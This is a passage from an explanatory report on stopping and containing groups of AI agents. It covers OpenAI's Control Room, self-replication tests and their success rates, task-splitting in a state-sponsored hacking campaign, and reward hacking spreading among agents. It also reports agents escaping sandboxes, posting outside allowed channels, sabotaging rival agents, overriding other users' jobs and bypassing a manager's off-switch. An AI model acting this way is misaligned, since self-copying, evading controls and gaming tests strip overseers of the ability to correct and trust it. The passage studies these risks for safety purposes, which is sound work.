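Ending the three processes stops the hotel booking if the agent hasn't yet submitted the form. But the agents' credentials may remain valid, so any other program with a copy could still use them. The Friday check will also still run, because a scheduler will start a new agent when it is due.

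Revoking the agents' credentials makes services refuse their later requests. This can take a while because some services accept a token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. The Friday check may continue after this step too, if the scheduler has its own credentials or the fares are public. Revocation also doesn't recover the traveller's money from the airline.

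To undo these effects, someone must cancel the ticket and delete the scheduled check. Both steps require access to the accounts, so an operator who has revoked all access needs another way in. A refund also depends on the airline's terms.

Some effects cannot be undone. In another incident that OpenAI describes, its long-running model posted a new training method on the public code-sharing site GitHub, although it had been told to post results only to the company's Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the same public contest had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one that Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 produced.

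### OpenAI's Control Room

In September 2026, OpenAI had trouble with even the first step, ending the process. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in a training sandbox found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

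In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping model workloads. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks these workloads across the company's research computers, including agents running in training and testing, and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. Separate monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model under observation. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's ID to Control Room. The next time that job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room has marked the job as stopped and, if so, refuses the request. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that Control Room covers until service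 returns.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system temporarily stores permissions instead of checking them each time. In effect, every job has a short lease that it must renew with a central authority. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

Cutting off the model's output is a good way to stop an agent tree, because each agent needs that output to choose its next action. This can halt children and orphans without anyone having to find them, as long as their requests go through the same system and carry the job's identification number.

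Refusing further output does not by itself end a command that is already running, such as a long download, and it cannot recall an email or refund a payment. It also could not stop an outside chatbot like the one the September agent consulted, because OpenAI does not control other providers' models.

The 35 seconds also start with the decision to intervene, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem. If Control Room had acted on September's alert at once, the agent would have been online for about 12 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours, and most of those 12 minutes would have been spent detecting the problem.

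OpenAI has tried to reduce its reliance on detection as well. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that training now runs without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet.

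The 35-second stop is not available to customers. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier-model research and that the company is extending it to other research jobs. OpenAI's public services run on a different, more centralised architecture and have their own emergency procedures, so a traveller using a web agent depends on those procedures and on the harness.

Stopping every agent would be harder still. Stan reports that experts doubt a single switch could shut down a large model, because such models run in data centres around the world that are built to keep working when one part fails. The company that made the model may not control all of these data centres. Reid and colleagues note that no central authority governs every agent on the open internet. An operator's stop order therefore reaches only its own agents. A group of agents may also resist correction when its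 individual members do not, even if one operator can reach them all.

### What tight limits cost

Capping the number of agents prevents some useful parallel work. If checking one hotel takes three minutes, one agent needs two hours to check 40, five agents need 24 minutes, and 40 agents need three minutes. A cap of five therefore makes the traveller wait 21 minutes longer than 40 agents would. That delay hardly matters for a holiday next summer, but it could matter in a sale that ends in 15 minutes. The delay is smaller for linked tasks, such as the trip's three bookings.

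Short leases can stop healthy agents. Suppose one renewal in a thousand fails, and each of the 155 descendants gets one attempt a minute. The tree would then lose about nine healthy agents in the first hour. If each agent can try three times before its lease runs out, the chance that all three attempts fail is one in a billion, provided the failures are independent. A network outage breaks that assumption because it can block every attempt at once.

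The more serious problem is that a deadline can leave a task half done. If it passes after the flight agent has paid £280 but before the hotel agent has found a room, the traveller may have a non-refundable ticket and nowhere to stay. A well-designed parent agent would place refundable holds on all the bookings before paying for any of them. It could also keep a reserve of time and computation, as White's shopping agent did, so that it could still cancel the holds and report back.

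A reserve makes sense when an agent has run out of time or money, but less so when the operator suspects that someone has hijacked it, since the agent could use the extra time to do more harm. In that case the operator should stop the agent immediately, even though a person may then have to sort out the bookings.

Pausing an agent is a compromise between stopping it and letting it continue. After several incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole session, pauses it if something looks wrong and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. A false alarm is therefore less disruptive than it would be if the monitor ended the task, so the monitor can be more sensitive. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often. For the trip, a pause would have to cover the child agents too, and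 the fare might go up while the traveller decided whether to continue.

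## Copies that run outside their creator's reach

A pause works only if someone can still reach the agent. Programmers were losing control of their own programs long before AI agents existed, and two early cases show what it takes to regain it.

### Two early worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. John Shoch and Jon Hupp built some of the first at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and described them in a 1982 publication. Their worms were meant to do useful jobs on idle office computers, such as testing the building's network. Each worm ran as a set of linked segments, one per machine. If a segment disappeared, the others found another idle machine and started a replacement.

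Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. They suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted. It crashed each machine it reached, and the worm then searched for another. Some of the computers were behind locked doors. The two researchers had built in an emergency signal to stop every copy, and it worked, but by then about 100 machines around the building had crashed.

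Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had no such signal when he released his worm on the internet on 2 November 1988. The worm checked each computer for an existing copy. Morris expected administrators to fake a positive result to protect their machines, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up until machines became unusable. By one guess at the time, the worm disrupted a tenth of the computers then online.

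A friend of Morris's sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so congested that they arrived too late. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but the computer could be reinfected until its administrator closed the security holes. Each site had to do this itself, and an appeals court put the cost per site at from $200 to more than $53,000.

Shoch and Hupp could stop every copy of their worm at once because they had prepared a command to do so and could reach all the copies over the network. If either condition is missing, stopping a worm means cleaning machines faster than it can reinfect them.

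### What a copy needs to keep running

Morris's worm was small enough to run on almost any suitable machine it could enter, but an AI agent needs more. If the trip agent starts a persistent copy on a rented server to watch for cheaper fares, the copy needs a model, computing power, money (or somebody else's resources), credentials and a way to restart after a crash.

| Need | For the fare-watching copy | Who could take it away |
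| :- | :- | :- |
| Model | Access to a company's model, or a model file of its own | The company; for a file, only whoever controls the machine |
| Computing power | A rented server | The hosting company |
| Money or stolen resources | A prepaid balance, or a server someone else is paying for | The payment provider, or the person paying |
| Credentials | Logins for the server and travel sites | The services that issued them |
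| A way to restart | A scheduled job, or another copy elsewhere | Whoever controls the scheduler or the other machine |

Losing any one of these can stop the copy, unless it has a spare. Two copies that run on different servers and restart each other, as the segments of the Xerox worm did, are therefore harder to remove than one copy with a timer.

### Hosted and downloadable models

Most web agents call a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers, so they never hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. An agent can copy its instructions, notes and passwords to a new machine, but the developer can still stop the copy by refusing its requests, as OpenAI's Control Room does with jobs inside OpenAI.

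Governments can also demand that a company cut off access to its models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security, not runaway agents, but the case shows that a hosted model has an owner who can receive such an order.

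This control works only if the company can identify the account the copy is using. A copy with several stolen keys could survive the loss of one, and a copy could also switch to another company's model.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* notes that users can modify these models for free and remove their safety guardrails. A developer can take the file off a public site but cannot delete it from computers that already have it. The owner of an infected machine can still wipe it, and a hosting company can still end the rental of a server running a copy. But somebody has to find each copy first, much as administrators had to with the Morris worm in 1988.

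An agent on a hosted model could also start a child that runs on an open-weight model. If the company hosting the parent's model then cut off the parent, the child could keep running.

### Agents that pay their own bills

Two projects have tried to create agents that don't depend on a person's money. Spore.fun, which began in late 2024, gave agents cryptocurrency wallets and had them issue digital tokens for people to buy. Successful agents were supposed to fund offspring with altered traits, and unsuccessful ones to shut down. The agents ran on hardware designed to stop even its operator from tampering with them, although an operator can still switch such hardware off.

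Conway's Automaton, released in early 2026, is an agent that pays for its own server and model use from a balance of digital currency. It can fund a child agent, and it stops running when it can no longer pay.

These designs show that an agent can hold money and spend it on computing. Earning the money is harder, and there is little public evidence that agents can do it. People set up both projects, and token sales depend on speculators rather than on customers paying for useful work. Better evidence would be an agent that covered its costs through such work for months, without top-ups. Even then, an agent that buys access to a hosted model could lose that access, however much money it had.

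### Tests of self-replication

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (2025), divides self-replication into obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, deploying them on new computers and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, and the model never had to do all the steps in a row. Completing the whole sequence would be harder, because four stages that each work half the time, independently, would all work in only one attempt in sixteen.

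In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that the success rate on its simplified replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Air and colleagues point out that companies gave autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules over roughly the same period. Anthropic's policy at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

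Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade Research, then tested the whole sequence. An agent had to break into a server through a website with one planted flaw, copy a model and its harness there, and get the copy to answer requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The hosted Claude and GPT models could not, so they installed the largest Qwen model, which meant they were creating a child on a different model rather than replicating themselves.

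| Model | Success when it attempted the task | Success in all runs, counting refusals |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0% | 0% |
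| Qwen3.6-35B | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues report the first column of results. The figures in the second column are lower mainly for GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen model, which refused more than half the time. But refusals offer limited protection, because the Qwen models' refusals varied with how the prompt described the task, and users can train refusals out of an open-weight model.

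The Qwen agents delegated the copying to a subagent to save context, and the largest one failed most often at that step. It took full control of the target in 30 runs but started the subagent in only 15 of them, and 9 runs ended with a working copy.

Some copies made further copies. In one run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India, each time by exploiting a different flaw. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

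A population of copies would grow only if each copy produced, on average, more than one successor before somebody removed it. Producing one successor takes an average of about 17 attempts at a 6% success rate, about three at 33%, and fewer than two at 81%. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failures take no longer, even 17 attempts would fit within a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. This rough estimate assumes that each copy can keep finding targets as easy as the ones in the test.

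### Replication without a data centre

The Qwen models have few suitable targets because they need servers with powerful graphics processors (GPUs). The largest runs on two Nvidia H100 GPUs, and its weights take up about 119 gigabytes. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, therefore looked at household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

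The team bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and split Google's open model Gemma4-26B across them to show that the hardware could run a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*). The model produced less than half a token a second, so a 500-token reply would take more than a quarter of an hour. In another test, a model with only 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, working out unfamiliar devices in a way that an ordinary worm can't.

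Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in a greatly simplified test on a small network of emulated Android devices. The team had made the hacking easy, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026.

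Such a worm would have no central point to shut off, but it would spread slowly. Stanciuc reports that each copy would take a day or more to make. If the number of copies doubled every two days and nobody removed any, one copy would become two million in about six weeks. That is roughly the size of Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly TV boxes like the ones the team bought.

The team estimates that a network the size of Kimwolf, with two million hijacked devices, would have only as much computing power as about 40 H100s, enough to run about 20 copies of Palisade's largest Qwen model. Spreading would also involve sending very large files between devices that do not normally communicate, and internet providers could notice this traffic and quarantine the affected customers.

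### How much the tests prove

Air and colleagues acknowledge that they made the targets easy and told the agents to replicate. Their servers had none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a real company might use, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt also named the target. The researchers think finding exploitable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step. The Toronto team's worm did search for its own targets, but within a test network.

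Palisade's detailed results weaken the usual reply that success rates are rising fast. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. The rise from 6% to 81% therefore came from better copying and setup, not better hacking, and is weak evidence of how either model would fare against a well-defended server.

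Other evidence suggests that models are getting better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found that by late 2025 models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. Objections based on weak targets are therefore likely to become less convincing, though these tests cannot show how soon.

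The institute's report, published in December 2025, found no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to copy themselves. But "spontaneously" excludes attempts prompted by a model's circumstances. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. An agent might therefore copy itself to help finish its work, without having any general wish to survive.

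The objection that agents were told to replicate does little to rule out deliberate misuse, because a criminal can give the same instruction. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control on its own. For such criminals, an open-weight model has a clear advantage over a hosted one, because no company can close their account.

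## Whether a group of safe agents is safe

Developers mostly test models one agent at a time, checking whether the agent refuses harmful requests, follows its instructions and accepts being stopped. If it passes, a deployer may assume that a tree of agents built from the same model will also be safe, because each agent in it is safe.

A group of agents stays within some limits as long as each agent does. For example, if the trip agent divides a budget among its children in advance and each child keeps to its share, the whole group stays within the budget. But a group of safe agents can be unsafe when safety depends on something that no single agent sees or does. Somebody can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, near-identical agents can all make the same mistake, and each agent can leave a problem for another to deal with.

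### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

If someone asks an agent to find out where a particular woman lives, when she will be on holiday and whether her house has an alarm, the agent has good reason to refuse. But if three child agents receive one question each, each sees only an ordinary search. A careful parent agent could still refuse the original request, but if a person splits it and takes each question to a separate agent, no agent sees the whole request.

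Hackers used this method on a large scale in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group built a system around Claude Code that split each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to subagents. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

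Besides splitting up the work, the operators posed as employees of security companies and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing, so the case does not show how far splitting alone would have got them. Claude hindered them by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them.

The campaign was eventually exposed by its sustained activity, a pattern across many tasks rather than a feature of any single one. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that many monitoring methods designed for single agents will not carry over directly to groups. A monitor that read all the tasks in a tree together would do better, although a person could still spread the tasks over several accounts or companies.

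Splitting a task among agents can also remove safeguards when nobody intends harm. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on two software projects and ten consulting proposals based on US enforcement cases. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. Agents working alone on the proposals always reasoned about ethics, but team members with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering it. Some team members raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored the emails and later stopped writing to them.

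An AI model graded the proposals, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of them without knowing the source. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the single agents' proposals 0.72 for ethics on average and the teams' proposals 0.38. As with the shared £600, child agents tend not to account for whatever their parent leaves out of their instructions.

### One mistake, 156 times

Consider again the tree of 156 agents, and suppose that each of them has a 1% chance of making a serious error. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one agent errs is

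1 − 0.99^156 ≈ 0.79

A tree of 156 agents that are each 99% reliable will probably contain at least one error if the agents err independently. If the agents are so alike that they all err on the same occasions, the chance of any error falls to 1%, but when one agent errs, all 156 do.

| | Independent errors | Perfectly shared errors |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Chance that at least one of 156 agents errs | 79% | 1% |
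| Chance that all 156 err together | Practically zero | 1% |
| Average number of agents that err | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Chance that three checkers all miss a fault, if each misses it 1% of the time | One in a million | One in 100 |

Independent errors are worse than shared ones when a single failure, such as one agent publishing the traveller's card number, is enough to do the damage. The reverse is true when agents are supposed to catch each other's mistakes, or when a service can cope with a few failures but not with 156 at once.

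Real agents fall somewhere in between. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small open model bet on the answers to two-choice questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between the copies' errors, written ρ, was about 0.70, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that N agents are worth:

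N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between copies. Even 156 copies would be equivalent to about 1.4 forecasters. The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent working alone. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that questions about misconceptions may inflate the correlation. Their models were also small and old by 2026 standards.

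Newer models also behave alike, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a game gave their branch of the code the same name. This was harmless, but the same tendency can overwhelm a shared service. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with programs that requested a place 30 times a second. This may make sense for one agent, but it is self-defeating when all of them do it. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

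Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Begin and colleagues found an error correlation of about 0.40 between models from different families, so ten agents are worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Buying models from several companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make similar mistakes, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a model's provider as a weak guide to whether it will fail independently.

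Very small differences between agents sometimes improve a group's results. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents on the same model tended to crowd onto the same option. Putting a different number in each agent's prompt raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.25 out of eight with one model, and from 5.04 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine agents the same number did not reliably help, so the benefit came from making the agents different. The different numbers did not help a third model, which kept choosing the same option.

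### Cheating that agents copy

Agents that start out making separate errors can also learn them from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and agents could pass it only by using a cheat that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit its correct code anyway or report the fault.

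When agents on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents shared a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably keep other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code fails.

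Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but was only 12% by the end when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

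The habit did not always last. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents stayed in the same conversation for a second problem, which started with an empty record. Of those whose first record had shown an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39%. An ordinary subagent may therefore be less likely to pick up a bad habit than a fork, which inherits its parent's conversation.

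The model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

Harmful ideas seem to spread less easily than useful shortcuts. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed one agent with instructions to spread an ideology in a team of six working on a software project. A call for AI systems to dominate humans took hold among agents on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, spread more widely. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions blocked nearly all of the spread, and the researchers call the risk real but currently limited. Vaid's cheat probably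 spread more easily because it helped agents finish their assigned work, whereas an ideology distracted them from it.

### Problems that no agent takes on

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why teams of agents can behave less safely than a single agent on the same model. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between catching cases and saving money. In one version a single agent did the whole job, and in the other a manager divided it among eight coders.

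With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but at most about five for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

The transcripts suggest a reason. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each person in a group does less about a problem than they would alone. Testing, discovering and fixing together statistically account for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams on the sepsis task. The explanation fits less well on a second task, a news recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the difference for only one of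 the models.

The researchers then tried several changes to the team. The table shows how much some of these changes raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the original team and averaged over five Claude models.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
| :- | :- |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety document | 15.2 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 |
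| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close it either. Making one named agent responsible worked better, probably because no other agent could be expected to do the job. The document seems to have worked differently, by making the coders more cautious without making them test more.

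For the trip, the parent could name one child as safety lead, to check the whole itinerary and the total price before anyone pays. The safety lead in the experiment could change any file in the project, which conflicts somewhat with least privilege. The trip's safety lead could have narrower powers, such as reading every booking and blocking a payment, without being able to spend money itself.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

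The agents in the sepsis team all worked for one principal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested groups in which each agent served a different user, and compared them with a single agent that served everyone. In one of its four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not.

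Many agents in the larger groups did nothing. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents on OpenAI's and Qwen's models acted too freely, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while agents on Opus 5 never did this.

In another setting, closer to the trip, personal assistants had to agree on a shared meal order or divide the cost of lodging. One user had a specific request, such as paying more than an even share. A single agent honoured that request about twice as often as a group of separate agents did.

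Better organisation closed some of these gaps. In the computing test, groups of four and eight users did better than the single agent once they had a leader told to rank jobs by value. In a test of scheduling urgent clinic appointments, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 groups from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. A single agent for everyone also requires every user to show it their request and trust it to treat them fairly, a drawback these scores don't measure.

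Conflict can do more damage than poor coordination. Anthropic gave three agents running on the same model contradictory orders to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran this four-hour test 120 times per model.

With every model, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly killed their rivals' processes and disguised their own code as another agent's. A parent agent that gave three children careless instructions could plausibly start the same kind of fight among them.

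Newer models were better at ending the conflict. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. However, some of the Mythos 5 truces came only after one agent had locked the others out. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest between their versions of the software, and the losers gave up the work their users had requested. This was more peaceful than sabotage, but the agents made a decision that belonged to their principals. In many other truces, the agents asked a person to step in.

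### Groups that resist correction

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible alone can form a group that is not corrigible.

Their proof starts from an earlier model with one agent and one person. The agent can act at once, wait for the person's approval or switch itself off. Waiting is useful when the agent is unsure whether its action would do good, because the person knows and can block a bad one. But the person sometimes chooses wrongly, so an agent that is confident enough prefers not to ask. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent waits if

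|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With σ and β both equal to 1, it waits as long as μ lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each would wait for the manager if the other agent were switched off. If both campaigns run, the firm gives 40% of its budget to the first and 60% to the second.

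If the second agent launches without asking, the first agent has a new reason not to wait. The manager might turn down the first agent's campaign and leave only the second's running, which the first agent expects to lose money. The first agent estimates that waiting is now worth −0.18 and launching is worth −0.10, so it launches too. The second agent faces a similar choice and also launches. Both agents bypassing the manager is the only outcome in which neither would do better by changing its own choice.

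When the value of the two actions together is the sum of their separate values, any number of individually corrigible agents remain corrigible as a group. But a small departure from this sum can be enough to break the guarantee. If running both campaigns brought an extra 0.15, an agent that valued its own campaign at 0.4 would value it at 0.55 when the other agent acted, and would stop waiting.

The value of a set of travel bookings is not the sum of their separate values either, because a non-refundable hotel room is useful with a flight but a loss without one. The guarantee therefore does not cover the trip agent's children, although this does not prove that they would resist correction.

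Agrawal and colleagues assume that the agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate and have fixed beliefs. But in an agent tree, a parent can tell its children to wait. The researchers note that communication or a chain of command could make the problem better or worse. Their model also lets agents override the manager. A control outside the agents, such as OpenAI's Control Room, prevents this, so the result matters most where no such control exists.

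A more encouraging theorem, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), extends a guarantee of corrigibility to agents that spawn other agents. It also limits the probability of a safety violation, even when the agents have learned their values imperfectly. The proof requires separate scores for obedience, limited impact and the task, with obedience always outweighing the task. It does not cover models trained by common methods, because those methods merge everything into one score.

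### Whether newer models close the gap

Newer models have narrowed some gaps between teams and single agents, but not reliably. When Shen and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the teams' disadvantage in ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on a sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on a news recommender. With OpenAI's models, they found differences in only some scenarios.

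Yet Srinivasan and colleagues used the same sepsis data with a different team design and found large gaps in models released after Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on that task, but on the news recommender it had the smallest, at three points. A deployer therefore can't infer from one task how a model will behave in a team on another.

Agents have also improved at sharing information, but they still have weaknesses. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, where the facts known to all four pointed to the wrong one. To choose correctly, agents had to volunteer what only they knew, and the others had to take it seriously. In the trip example, the train agent would need to speak up if it alone knew about a strike. Groups on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the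 facts was right nearly every time.

Developers publish few safety tests of groups of agents. In August 2026, Anderson found only two sorts of multi-agent evaluation in the safety reports accompanying new models: some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and a simulated business competition. Neither would necessarily reveal the reasoning seen in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when some of OpenAI's agents continued the attack because their peers were already doing it.

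## Agents that left their boundaries in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, agents acted outside the limits people had set for them. The most serious was the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the agents in the two largest cases. Few of those agents had created one another, so any conclusions about spawning drawn from these incidents should be cautious.

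### What containment means on the web

Unlike a program that only calculates, a web agent can't do its work on a machine with no outside connection. Containing it therefore means enforcing limits on what it may read and change, and whom it may contact. The trip agent, for example, might be allowed to read any travel site, change only the traveller's own bookings, and contact hotels and airlines but not other people's agents.

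The stricter way to do this is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out whatever actions a model requests, such as editing a presentation. OpenAI switched off internet access for some tasks, but the agents still needed to install software. It therefore let them fetch software from Artifactory, an internal package service outside the sandboxes that many agents shared.

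A looser restriction lets an agent browse but not alter what it finds. This is hard to enforce because visiting a site always sends it something, if only an address, and the site's owner decides what to do with it. Limits on contact between agents are even harder to enforce, because any two agents can communicate if both can reach a place where either can leave text.

The intended limits differed in four cases from 2026:

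| Agents | Could read | Could change | Could contact |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| OpenAI's hacking tests | Software packages, but not the internet | Their own sandboxes and the test target | No other agents |
| OpenAI's web look-up tasks | The public web | Nothing on the web | No other agents |
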